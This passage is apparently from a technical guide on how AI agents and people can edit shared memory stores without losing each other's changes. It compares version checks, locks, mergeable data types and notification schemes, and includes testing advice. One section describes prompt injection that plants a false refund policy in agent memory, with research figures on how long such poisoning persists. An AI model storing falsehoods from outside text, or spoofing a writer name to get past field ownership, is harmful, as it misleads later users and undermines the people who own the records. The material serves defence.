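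The weakness of a condition check is that it tests only what somebody thought to list. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover:

| Change after the agent's read | Condition check | Version check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot | Missed | Blocked |
| The approval for granting a role expires | Missed | Blocked |
| Someone else starts replacing the same credential | Missed | Blocked |
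| A job starts using a file the agent is about to delete | Missed | Missed |
| The quota for extra workers runs out | Missed | Missed |

The version check stopped the three hazards that changed the agent's target record but missed the other two, which changed separate tables. Since the researchers chose all five to fall outside the conditions, the results don't show how often real conditions are incomplete.

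A condition check, like a field token, is safe only if the agent writes just the fields it means to change, as ShiftGuard's operations do. A version check is safer for prose notes, because the agent replaces whole passages and can't easily list every fact it relies on.

The two checks also work together. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a system from a different team than CoAgent's. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund is still valid. If it falls to £50, or another worker pays the refund first, the agent must not go ahead. When a version changes, ATR rechecks the conditions that depend on the changed data. If they still hold, it sends the action with the version token it has just checked. This avoids the fresh-token error because ATR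 has re-examined the decision against that same version, and the action doesn't write back any old text.

In ATR's tests, a rule that restarted after any version change discarded all 84,000 plans that were still valid, while ATR kept them all. Both blocked all 126,000 invalid actions. These runs repeat only 15 scripted cases, and the same rules define the conditions and the right answers, so the results mainly confirm that the program works as designed. In a more informative test, the researchers randomly removed the recorded link to a critical fact in 5% of unsafe cases, and ATR let through 5.05% of the unsafe actions.

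### Locking other writers out

A lock stops others from writing to a record until the lock's holder has finished. If the refund agent had locked the note at 10:00, the person who tried to save "14 days" at 10:02 would have had to wait until 10:05. Nobody has to redo any work, but other writers have to wait while the agent prepares its edit.

Locks work well when a program takes them after the model has finished drafting. Zheng and colleagues tried this on the file that another job had started using. They first added a check for such jobs before deletion, but when the two operations overlapped, the database still wrongly deleted the file in all 100 trials. They then made both writers lock the file's record before reading or changing anything, and no deletion went wrong. The median deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

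Locks held while a model reasons do much worse. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor's agents claimed tasks by locking a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting didn't help. The runtime should therefore take and release any locks itself.

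Agents that lock several records can also deadlock. If agent A locks the refund note, agent B locks the exchange note, and each then needs the other's note, neither can proceed. In the CoAgent experiments, Lyu and colleagues counted 0.81 deadlocks per trial. The agents read widely at the start and took a shared lock on everything they read, then blocked each other as soon as they tried to write.

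The cost of locking depends on the workload. Khan found that locking added almost no model cost on two of three workloads. On the third, where three agents passed a case along, it raised the cost of a session by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A lock has to expire, as STORM's reservations do, so it still needs to be paired with a version check. If an agent's lock expires at 10:04 and a person saves a change 30 seconds later, only a version check can stop the agent's 10:05 write from erasing that change.

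Cursor eventually gave each worker its own copy of the code and a narrow task, and accepted that their changes would sometimes conflict. Its agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak, and Lin reports that they usually fixed each other's errors quickly. Compilers and tests catch many mistakes in code, but they wouldn't catch a wrong refund period in a policy note.

### Page locks in Chroma's Foundation

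Chroma uses locks for the agents' reasoning and version checks for the writes. In its Foundation system, each agent works through a batch of source material for several minutes, searching the wiki for pages to read and update. Escriva explains why one long transaction per batch didn't suit this work. With a version check at the end, a change to any page the agent had read would discard the whole batch, and a retry would be just as likely to fail. With ordinary locks, agents would find pages in different orders and deadlock, which is usually resolved by undoing one agent's work.

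Chroma's replacement, called Fission, works as follows:

1. An agent locks a page when it first reads it. Seeing the page in search results doesn't lock it.
2. If an older batch holds the lock, the agent waits. If a younger batch holds it, the younger batch has to stop and release all its locks. Agents therefore only ever wait for older batches, which makes a deadlock impossible.
3. The stopped batch keeps every page update it has already made.
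4. It then starts again with its original arrival time, so newer batches can't keep pushing it aside.
5. Underneath, a short version-checked transaction saves each page.

Escriva argues that a correct fact on one page is no less useful because the agent later lost a lock on another. When the agent retries, it can find its earlier work and continue. In one recorded case, an agent found its account of a server failure already on the page and recognised it from the source identifiers.

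This only works if the wiki makes sense wherever the agent stops. Escriva reports that agents with a to-do list usually add content before linking to it. But suppose an agent is replacing gift-card refunds with exchanges, and it loses its locks after deleting the refund rule but before adding the exchange rule. Customers then have neither option until the retry, so those two edits should be in one transaction.

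Escriva doesn't report how much time or work Fission saves, so it is supported only by Chroma's reasoning and experience. Some of the waiting seems unnecessary, since only about 40% of the batches that lost their locks while waiting to read went back to the contested page on the retry.

### Adding entries and reconciling them later

Writers that only append can't erase each other's text. *Mem++* (2026) describes a memory store in which every document becomes a permanent row with its text, author and date. A later process can mark an older row as superseded, but nothing deletes the row or changes its text. Appending can also be fast. Engram, the system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), aims to save each new entry in under 50 milliseconds without calling a model. A background process then extracts facts and looks for contradictions, calling a model only when simpler rules can't settle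 them.

The drawback is that somebody still has to decide which entry is right. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) warns that a store without this reconciliation fills up with duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions.

A careless rule for reading entries can also bring the lost update back. Suppose a person adds "Refunds: 14 days" at 10:02, and at 10:05 the agent, which last read the record at 10:00, adds "Refunds: 30 days, including gift cards". Both entries survive, but a program that returns the latest one gives the customer 30 days, which applies last-writer-wins at the read instead of the write. If each entry records the version its author had read, the reconciling program can detect that the 10:05 entry was based on older information. That program also changes shared records, so it needs its own version checks.

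*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) tested whether showing contradictions to an agent helps. On 282 questions about conflicting facts, keeping only the latest fact and showing every version both gave 97.5% accuracy, because the latest fact was usually right. When the system declined to answer unclear cases, accuracy fell to 64.9%. In a synthetic task where agents could verify a fact before acting, the methods that kept contradictions visible always succeeded. Keeping only the latest fact succeeded 60% of the time and led to confident wrong actions in the other 40%. Preserving disagreement is therefore useful when an agent or person can check it, but it can reduce accuracy when the only options are to answer or decline.

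### Data types that merge automatically

Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, let several writers work on separate copies and guarantee that the copies end up the same. A simple example is a set of tags that only grows. If one agent adds "refunds" and another adds "gift cards", the merged set has both, whichever arrives first. A text CRDT gives every character its own ID, so two insertions at the same place both survive.

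*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used a text CRDT to let up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents write one program together. The copies converged without a failed merge in all 600 runs, half of which were parallel. Depending on the task, parallel work ranged from 21% faster than sequential work to 39% slower, partly because parallel agents wrote much more code on complex tasks.

Matching copies can still contain a broken program. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and put the rate of conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations, at 5–10%. The same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Those figures can't average to 5–10%, so the true rate is unclear.

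A conditional write is still better for claiming tasks. In CodeCRDT, an agent writes its name beside a task, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts work if its name is still there. But Pugachev reports that updates take 50 milliseconds to spread at the median, and 200 milliseconds or more in the slowest 5% of cases, so two agents could each see their own name and do the same task. If one server accepted a claim only while the task was unassigned, it would refuse the second agent's claim.

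Mergeable types work for tags, counters and lists of separate observations, but not for statements that contradict each other, such as two different refund periods. Khan recommends version checks for those.

### Notifying agents while they work

If the refund agent had received a notification at 10:02 that the refund period was now 14 days, it could have corrected its draft before sending it. CoAgent coordinates agents mainly through such notifications.

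Sending every change to every agent can create an endless loop. Suppose agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Each correction changes the other agent's input, so neither finishes. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents before they start:

1. The runtime fixes an order, such as A before B. The final result should match what the agents would have produced one at a time in that order.
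2. Every tool declares which records it reads and writes.
3. The agents work at the same time, and their writes take effect immediately. When an agent reads a record, the runtime hides changes by agents that come after it in the order.
4. If A changes something B has read, B gets a message before its next step, decides whether the change matters, and repairs the affected work. B's changes never send a message to A.
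5. If A's write arrives after B's write to the same record, the runtime undoes B's write where necessary and restores the right order. Each tool saves what it needs for this before it acts.
6. Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, wait until every earlier agent has finished.

Lyu and colleagues tested five methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials of each:

| Method | Speed relative to one agent at a time | Tokens relative to one agent at a time | Main problem |
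|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.0 | 1.0 | No parallel work |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1.0 | Only 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 1.04 | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Refuse and start over | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| Notify and repair | 1.4 | 1.15 | Agent misjudged the message in 5% of trials |

For the faulty image copied during its repair, the run took 32.8 seconds with notification and 53.1 seconds with locks. Starting over took about twice as long as notification.

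CoAgent's guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, each agent can complete its task correctly when it runs alone. Second, each agent acts only through registered tools that access only the records they declare, and it reads each message before its next action. Third, an agent that gets a message about a change correctly judges whether the change matters and repairs exactly the work that depended on what changed.

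If the last assumption fails, the result can be wrong without producing an error, whereas a version check refuses a stale write regardless of the model's judgment. An ordinary command line doesn't meet the second assumption, so CoAgent uses a separate agent to build declared tools on request.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage over version checks. In this test, agents whose writes were refused discarded all their work, and Lyu and colleagues didn't try short retries in which the agent sees what changed. They also designed the task pairs to conflict and used one inexpensive model, so the speeds don't predict results on ordinary work.

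People don't fit into CoAgent's order either, because someone who edits the refund note in a browser has no rank and their edit doesn't pass through the agents' tools. For notes that people also edit, the runtime can send messages as an early warning and still check the version at each write. It should keep the old version token until the agent has reread the note.

### Choosing a method

The most useful number is rt in the formula, the average number of edits other writers make between an agent's read and its write. Starting over after each refusal adds about 16% to the work when rt is 0.15, and a write takes 2.7 attempts on average when rt is 1. The boundaries below are rough, and they are higher when retries are short.

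| Time from read to write | Edits by others in that time | Cost of a lost edit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Few | Any | Version check, with the program repeating the read and the calculation |
| Minutes | Below 0.15 | Any | Version check, starting over if necessary |
| Minutes | 0.15 to 1 | High, as in a policy | Version check, redoing only the affected part |
| Minutes | Above 1 | High, as in a policy | One owner for the record, or a short lock for the retry, with a version check behind it |
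| Minutes | Above 1, mostly harmless | High, but the action depends on a few known fields | Condition check, writing only the fields that change |
| Minutes, including a wait for approval | Any | Very high, as in a payment | Condition check and version check together |
| Minutes, across many pages | Above 1 | Moderate, and each page is useful alone | Page locks that keep finished work, with version-checked page writes |
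| Minutes or hours, with all writers in one runtime | Above 1 | Moderate, and the runtime can undo writes | Notification, with a version check at the write where the store allows it |
| Any | Above 1 | Low, as in separate observations | Append now and reconcile later |
| Any | Above 1 | Low, as in tags and counters | Mergeable data type |

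## What a correct version check lets through

A version check detects changes to a record but can't detect mistakes in the new text, so the store accepts any write that carries the current token. In the fresh-token error, a tool attaches the token for a version the agent never read. The mistakes below can happen even when the agent has read exactly the version it replaces.

Suppose the refund note is at version 8. It allows refunds for 14 days, and the person has also added the sentence "Sale items are not refundable." Each of these mistakes passes the check:

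| Mistake | Result | Control that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a figure it read earlier | Version 9 says 30 days again | A check for old text coming back |
| The agent rewrites the note and drops a sentence | The rule on sale items disappears | A check on deleted text |
| The agent adds a second note | One note says 30 days, the other 14 | One source record for each fact |
| The company changes its policy and nobody edits the note | The note says 14 days, but the real period is 21 | An owner and a review date |
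| Text from outside tells the agent to store a falsehood | Version 9 promises refunds at any time | Read-only access or human approval |
| A job rebuilds the whole store from an older copy | The new store says 30 days | A second comparison before the switch |

### Old figures after a fresh read

Suppose the agent reads version 7 at 10:00 and version 8 at 10:04. Its context now contains both "30 days" and "14 days". If it writes "30 days" with token 8, the store accepts the write.

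Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, measured how often models rely on outdated information when newer information is available. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a user says something and later makes it untrue without saying so. In one, the user cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The researchers buried both remarks in a long chat history and asked three kinds of question. The scores below are averages over the benchmark's two types of conflict:

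| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 80.5% | 59% | 22% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 63% | 31% | 23% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 22% | 4% | 2% |

The last question assumes the outdated fact is still true, and even the best model usually accepted that assumption. Instructions to agents often contain such assumptions. If a manager writes "add gift cards to our 30-day refund policy", the agent has a reason to write "30 days" even though the note it has just read gives 14.

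A newer model still makes these errors. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna. It scored 69.8% with the full chat history in its prompt, and between 36% and 57% when each of four memory systems replaced that history. They used their own prompts and scoring, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The benchmark is also harder than the refund note, where the person plainly replaced one number with another.

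Khan had four agents edit one shared record. In half of the runs, one agent stopped rereading the record after the fifth step and worked from a copy made at the start, but its writes still carried the current version number, so the version check accepted them. A model judged the final text to be corrupted in 29.1% of these runs, compared with 40.6% of runs in which every agent read the latest text. Khan's explanation is that agents with the same fresh text all proposed the same fix, while the outdated agent worked on something else. The test confirms that a version check can't detect this error, but it doesn't show how much harm the error does, because four agents editing one text often corrupted it even when they all read the latest version.

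The runtime can catch this error with the comparison described earlier for retries. It keeps the text of every version the agent has read and holds any draft that changes "14 days" back to a value from an older version. The comparison should run on every write, because in this case the store accepts the write and there is no retry.

### Sentences lost in a rewrite

If the agent sends back the whole note, it has to reproduce every sentence it didn't mean to change. It may leave out "Sale items are not refundable" or shorten it in a way that changes its meaning.

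Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields of work. They asked a model to make an edit and then, in a new session, to undo it. In one task, the model split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense and then merged the files again. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost or altered about a quarter of the content on average:

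| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

Large losses, meaning drops of at least ten points in one round trip, account for about 80% of the damage, so a run of good edits is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. In the refund note, an alteration might change "14 days" to "40 days", which is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

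Adding a gift-card line is much easier than these tasks, most of which required the model to reorganise the document. Short documents also fared better. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 750 words, but only 59.9% of documents ten times as long. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) calls the benchmark a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage by verifying each step. The models date from early 2026 or before, and scores had been rising fast. The version of GPT-4o tested, from November 2024, preserved only 14.7%.

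A full rewrite doesn't always lose information. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes a small test with a memory that covered two projects, only one of which had news. Two updates rewrote the whole memory, and two changed only the part about the project with news. All four kept the tested facts about both projects, although a full rewrite could change how the memory described the other project.

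The simplest check for deleted text compares the draft with version 8 and lists every sentence that is missing or different. If the agent's task was to add a line, the runtime can block the write whenever the list isn't empty. This will also block harmless rewording, but an agent adding a line doesn't need to reword anything.

Reorganising the note may change almost every sentence. The runtime can then compare the details that matter most, such as numbers, dates, names and the word "not", and show a person any that have disappeared. It would flag a draft that says "40 days" because the 14 is gone. It would miss a draft that kept the 14 but applied it to exchanges, so a person should still read a reorganised policy before the agent saves it.

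Better tools may not be enough to stop agents from rewriting files. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and the models' scores after 20 edits fell by about six points on average. The models still wrote out many of the files in full. A runtime can prevent this by offering only a tool that replaces or inserts a passage.

### Notes that contradict each other

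The agent can also leave the refund note alone and create /policies/gift-cards.md with the line "Unused gift cards are refundable within 30 days." The condition for creating a record only tests whether the path is free. Both notes are now current, and the answer a customer receives depends on which one the next agent finds.

Memory systems that extract facts from conversations often store a new fact without updating the outdated one. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested. When new information arrived, LightMem looked up the three most similar entries in its memory, and these included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update, so the old and new entries usually remained side by side.

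When a question assumed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new one in 77.5% of cases, but 99% of its answers in those cases were still wrong.

Memory systems also miss updates in other tests, although a model built for the job can do much better. *HaluMem* (2025) found that most systems missed more than half of the updates they should have made. A system described in *MemReader* (2026) later missed only 5.1% of updates on the medium-length version of the same test and made 94.6% correctly.

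Chao and colleagues built a prototype that looks for old entries affected by each new fact. It then keeps each entry, replaces it, marks it outdated or marks the current state as unknown. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the score on their benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype did worst, averaging 37.5%, on ordinary requests that gave no hint of a change, such as the commute request. For the gift-card note, the same approach would mean searching for an existing refund rule before creating a file, and editing that rule if there is one.

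Contradictions can also build up inside a single record. In Khan's test of four agents writing one text, described earlier, every final text contradicted itself with the version check on, compared with 85.6% under last-writer-wins. With the check and retries, 53% of the agents' attempted changes ended up in the text, compared with 25% under last-writer-wins.

Last-writer-wins threw away three quarters of the work, and most of the texts still contradicted themselves, so it isn't a remedy. The exact gap is uncertain because a model scored the texts and nobody compared its ratings with a person's. It is safer to have a single agent write any text that has to state one position.

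### Copies that outlive a correction

A correct edit can also contradict other notes that repeat the old fact. Suppose the agent once read "30 days" and wrote in a separate summary that customers have a month to return things. When the person changes the refund note to 14 days, the summary stays the same.

Agents write many such copies. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and it used existing memories to create new ones. Deleting the original message leaves all of these copies in place.

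Goel and colleagues tested whether users could correct or delete what a memory system had stored. Each of 100 scenarios contained a chain of related facts. The user changed one fact and asked the agent to forget another. An edit succeeded only if the agent gave the right answer before the request and only the updated answer afterwards, including for facts that depended on the changed one. The best system deleted 47 of 100 facts, and no system succeeded on more than 6 of 164 edits. The researchers connected each system through a common interface that left out some of its features, so the systems may do better without it. Even so, asking an agent to correct a fact is a poor substitute for checking that the old version is gone.

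The remedy is to keep one source record for each fact and link every derived note to the version it came from, as PlanFence does for plans. A program can then find the summary when the refund note changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends marking affected copies invalid and rebuilding them from the source material. For a single number, referring to the source is simpler than copying it. The gift-card rule can read "within the refund period in /policies/refunds.md", which stays correct if the period changes.

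### Policies that change outside the store

Suppose the finance team agrees by email on Tuesday to extend the refund period to 21 days, but nobody edits the note. On Wednesday the agent reads "14 days", adds the gift-card line and sends the current token, so the version check accepts the edit. Checking the agent's whole read set wouldn't help, because none of the records has changed. The edit also makes the problem harder to spot, since the note now looks as if somebody checked it on Wednesday.

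If the agent can read the email, it might notice the conflict. This is harder when the news affects the policy only indirectly, as when a new supplier contract rules out late returns. In the STALE benchmark, on requests that gave no hint of a change, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% when the old and new remarks concerned the same fact, but 55% when the new fact undermined the old one indirectly. If the decision was made in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, no check on the agent's side can find it.

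The note therefore needs an owner and a date on which the owner last confirmed it, separate from the date of the last edit:

`source: finance decision 41; owner: finance team; confirmed: 3 November; review by: 3 February`

Agents can edit the gift-card line but not the refund-period line. After the review date, the runtime sends the finance team a request to confirm the refund period before an agent relies on it.

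The formula used for collisions also helps choose the review interval. Suppose the policy changes once a year on average, at random times, and people always forget to edit the note. With a review every three months, the note has a 22% chance of being out of date just before a review and is wrong about 12% of the time. With monthly reviews, these figures fall to 8% and 4%. Frequent reviews are worthwhile for refund periods and prices, but not for text that rarely changes.

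### Falsehoods planted by outside text

Agents read emails, web pages and documents that strangers can write. Some of these contain instructions aimed at the agent, a technique known as prompt injection. Suppose a customer's complaint includes a fake company update telling the agent to record that all purchases are refundable at any time. The agent reads version 8 of the refund note and adds the false rule with token 8. The token matches the current version, so the store accepts the write. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, because later agents will read the false rule as company policy.

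Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how long such text keeps its influence. They ran agents through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and planted an instruction in one tool result during the first task. They then compared five memory systems:

| Measure | Lowest system | Highest system |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which memory stored some of the planted text | 61% | 99% |
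| Runs in which at least one later task followed it | 15% | 46% |

When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the researchers used a stronger version of the planted text, the agent followed it in 0% to 45% of runs on later tasks. The planted text was meant to change what the agent did, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would rely on a false policy. But they show that a single bad document can affect an agent's work long after the agent has finished with it.

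Screening helps but lets some planted text through. When Goel and colleagues placed misleading entries in one memory system, the agent's answers were unaffected in 40% of 360 attacks without screening. That rose to 82% when a model screened entries as the agent retrieved them, and to 85% when it screened them before storage. Against the hardest type of attack, screening before storage left the answers unaffected 68% of the time. Screening can also discard good information. In a separate test, a filter that enforced users' rules about what to remember dropped about 16% of the facts it should have kept.

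Access control is more dependable, because it doesn't require a model to recognise the trick. An agent that reads customers' messages should have read-only access to /policies/ and save any proposed change under /pending/ for a person to review. Anthropic's service supports this, since a session can have up to eight stores with different access. The proposal should include where the claim came from, because a reviewer who sees "source: customer email" beside a new refund rule has a good reason to reject it.

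### Jobs that rebuild a whole store

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that tidies a memory store. A model reads the store together with up to 100 past sessions and writes a reorganised copy to a new store. The job takes minutes to a few hours and never changes the original. The user can review the new store, then attach it to future sessions or discard it.

This design protects the original but can still lose edits made during the job:

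| Time | Event | Original store | New store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The job copies the original | 30 days | 30 days |
| 10:02 | A person edits the refund note | 14 days | 30 days |
| 12:00 | The job finishes | 14 days | 30 days |
| 12:10 | The team switches agents to the new store | 14 days, unused | 30 days, in use |

The person's edit is still in the original store, which agents no longer read. Nobody has overwritten it, so a version check has no write to refuse. If 500 notes each get one edit a day, people and agents will change about 40 of them during a two-hour job. Anthropic's documentation describes no step that carries these edits over, and it suggests archiving or deleting the original after the switch.

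Sessions that are still running add to the problem. Anthropic doesn't let a developer replace a store during a session, so those agents keep writing to the original after new sessions have moved to the copy. A safer switch works like this:

1. Before starting the job, save the path, text and hash of every note in the original.
2. When the job finishes, review the new store, but don't attach it yet.
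3. Stop starting sessions that can write to the original, pause other writers such as people and scripts, and wait for running sessions to end.
4. Compare the original with the saved list. Make every addition, edit and deletion since then in the new store too, using a merge or asking an agent to redo the change.
5. Attach the new store to new sessions, and archive the original instead of deleting it.

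If the list is saved before the job starts, an edit made just before the copy will show up as a change. At worst, somebody tries to apply it again and finds it already there.

The review in the second step should check which value the job kept when entries contradicted each other, as well as whether any text was lost. Anthropic says the job replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. If an agent mistakenly wrote "30 days" after the person wrote "14 days", the job would keep "30 days". The job's instructions can name content to preserve, but Anthropic warns that commands to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so somebody has to make such corrections directly in the new store.

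Running the job repeatedly on its own output may do gradual damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles, all of which it could solve without memory. Its accuracy fell to 52.6% after ten rounds when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% after 50 rounds when it wrote them from all the solutions together.

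They also let coding agents manage their own memory over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model lost at least ten points from its best score, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without. One cause was that rewriting the lessons dropped the conditions under which they applied. A policy can lose its exception in the same way if "14 days, except for sale items" becomes "14 days". These experiments tested puzzle-solving advice, not company facts, so the rates won't carry over. The comparison still favours rebuilding a store from the original records each time over summarising the previous summary, so the team has to keep those records.

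### Deciding whose edit has priority

A version check gives priority to whoever saves first. Suppose a person opens the refund note at 10:00 to correct the refund period, and the agent saves a minor change at 10:02. When the person saves at 10:05, the store refuses the write. The agent's edit has blocked a decision by the head of finance, and the version token doesn't identify either of them. Once the decision is saved, the agent can still read it and overwrite it by sending the current token.

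The strictest way for an organisation to set priorities is to give agents read-only access, which suits policies they only need to consult. Human approval is more flexible, but each approval has to apply to one draft and one version. If a manager approves a change to version 8 and somebody saves version 9 before the runtime sends the change, the store should refuse the write and the manager should see the new comparison, because the write could otherwise replace text the manager never saw.

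If every edit needed approval, people would soon click "yes" without reading. The runtime can request approval less often by checking the note's history for who last changed each line. It lets the agent add lines and change lines that agents wrote, and requests approval only when a draft changes or deletes a person's line. This works only if the history records people and agents under different names.

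For records with separate fields, the store can enforce ownership itself. Kubernetes, the cluster software in the earlier example of the faulty image, does this through a feature called server-side apply. Each writer gives a name and sends only the fields it wants to control, and the server records who owns each field. Suppose the refund policy is such a record, finance owns the refund period of 14 days, and the agent owns the gift-card field:

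| The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Apply a new gift-card rule | Accepted |
| Apply a new gift-card rule and a refund period of 30 days | Refused, with a message naming finance as the owner |
| The same request with the "force" option | Accepted, and the agent now owns the refund period |
| Change the refund period with an ordinary update | Accepted, and the agent now owns the refund period |

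The rule in the second row catches the stale "30 days" even when the agent has a current version token. The last two rows show ways around this protection. Kubernetes recommends that its automated controllers use force on the fields they manage, because a program often can't resolve a conflict. An agent that edits policies should stop and report the conflict, so its tool should offer neither the force option nor ordinary updates. The runtime should also set the writer's name. Kubernetes accepts whatever name the writer gives, so an agent that called itself "finance" could change the refund period without causing a conflict.

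Field ownership doesn't replace the version check, because the agent's own field can still contradict one that finance has changed, as with field tokens. If the agent also sends the version it read, which Kubernetes supports, the server will refuse the edit when finance has changed the record since then.

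## Testing the protection and recovering lost edits

A team can test whether a system protects people's edits by pausing an agent after it reads a record, changing the record by hand, and letting the agent continue. The manual change should still be in the record when the agent has finished. The team can run this test on a copy of the store before accepting a system, even if the supplier says that edits are protected.

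### One trial with the refund note

1. Set the note to a known text, with a refund period of 30 days.
2. Ask the agent to add the gift-card line.
3. When the agent calls its write tool, have the runtime hold the call before it sends anything to the store. By then the agent has read the note and finished its draft.
4. Change the refund period in the editor that people normally use. Choose a different number for each trial, such as 11, 13 or 17 days, so that text left over from an earlier trial can't look like a success.
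5. Release the call and wait for the whole task to end, including any retries and delayed syncing.
6. Read the note from the store, and save its text with every response the agent received.

The test program should wait for a signal that the agent has reached the pause, not for a fixed delay. *Taming the Concurrency* (2014), a paper on testing multithreaded software, warns that developers usually choose such delays by trial and error, and that a test that uses them can fail even when the program has no bug.

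The stored text determines whether the trial passes. A write can return a success code even though it erased an edit, and a refused write can lead to a retry that erases the edit a minute later. The agent's transcript is also unreliable, because it may not show the order in which tool calls took effect. Khan tested a standard component of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The component runs several tool calls at once. In all 33 turns with more than one call, the transcript listed the results in the intended order, but in 24 of them the simulated tools had taken effect in a different order.

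A test's result can also depend on when the tester looks. In the deer-flow bug that Khan reproduced, a to-do list stayed visible while the agent worked and disappeared when the run finished.

### Where to pause and what to change

Holding the write tool exposes a missing version check, and also a tool that looks up a fresh token just before it writes. It doesn't expose a check that is separate from the write, because the person's edit comes before both. That fault needs a pause inside the tool:

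| Pause | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| Before the write tool starts | No version check, or a fresh token sent with old text |
| Between the tool's check and its write | A check that isn't atomic with the write |
| After a refusal, before the retry | A retry that resends the old draft or ignores a second edit |

If the tool locks the record, the person's edit must wait and the test could hang. Zheng and colleagues gave their competing writer a 250-millisecond limit and recorded any trial in which the edit did not land in time. Such a trial shows that the lock worked, but the tester shouldn't count it as a collision that the version check caught.

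The person's edit should vary too:

| Edit during the pause | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Changes "30 days" in the sentence the agent is editing | The new number is in the note, and the agent's line is either there too or waiting for review |
| Adds "Sale items are not refundable." elsewhere in the note | Both the sentence and the gift-card line are in the note |
| Rules out gift-card refunds in /policies/exceptions.md | The agent drops its line or asks a person |
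| Deletes the note | The note stays deleted, and the agent asks a person |
| Corrects a spelling mistake | The correction and the gift-card line are both in the note |
| Nothing | The gift-card line is in the note after one attempt |

For the first row, the tester asks the agent to add "including gift cards" to the refund sentence itself. A system that checks only the refund note's version will fail the third row, so the team should decide beforehand whether it needs the protection that row tests.

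A store that refused all of the agent's writes could pass the first, third and fourth rows, so the test also needs rows in which the gift-card line must reach the note. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution in *MemTX* when they tested shared agent memory. They combined 60 cases in which a system should block something with 30 in which it should let legitimate work through. A harder set added 40 traps and 16 controls, and its traps had to remain effective against an agent that repairs a refused request and tries again.

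Testers should run every row through every route that can change the record, including the mounted directory, connectors and background jobs. They should also test with the roles reversed, because a system that stops agents from overwriting people's edits may still let people overwrite an agent's. In this test, a person opens the note in the web console, the agent saves a change, and the person then saves from the console.

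A simpler test, which needs no pause, is to have several agents add a different line to one record at the same time, then count the lines. Khan did this with four agents sharing a memory block on a Letta server. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions silently disappeared, which is what would happen if only one survived each round. Letta's guide describes its insert tool as safe for several agents to use at once, so either these agents changed the block another way or the guide is wrong.

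### Why a timed test can miss the fault

In a timed test, agents and simulated people edit the same records at realistic rates, and nobody controls when their edits collide. The test measures how often agents have to retry, how long tasks take and how many edits the agents drop. It may also produce collisions that nobody thought to script, but it can easily miss a fault that depends on a very short time gap.

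In their PostgreSQL experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the method that checked first and then wrote unconditionally. When they forced a harmful change into the gap between the check and the write, the method failed in all 1,600 trials. In the timed test, it produced at most one unsafe write in each set of 400 attempts. With sixteen competing writers, 0.3 seconds of simulated thinking and mostly harmful changes, they found unsafe writes in 66.0% of attempts with no check, but observed none with the separate check.

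The collision formula explains the difference. In that last configuration, another writer changed the record during 78% of attempts, which works out to about five changes a second. If the gap between check and write lasts 0.2 milliseconds, a change falls inside it at most once in 1,000 attempts. A run of 400 attempts would miss the fault at least two-thirds of the time.

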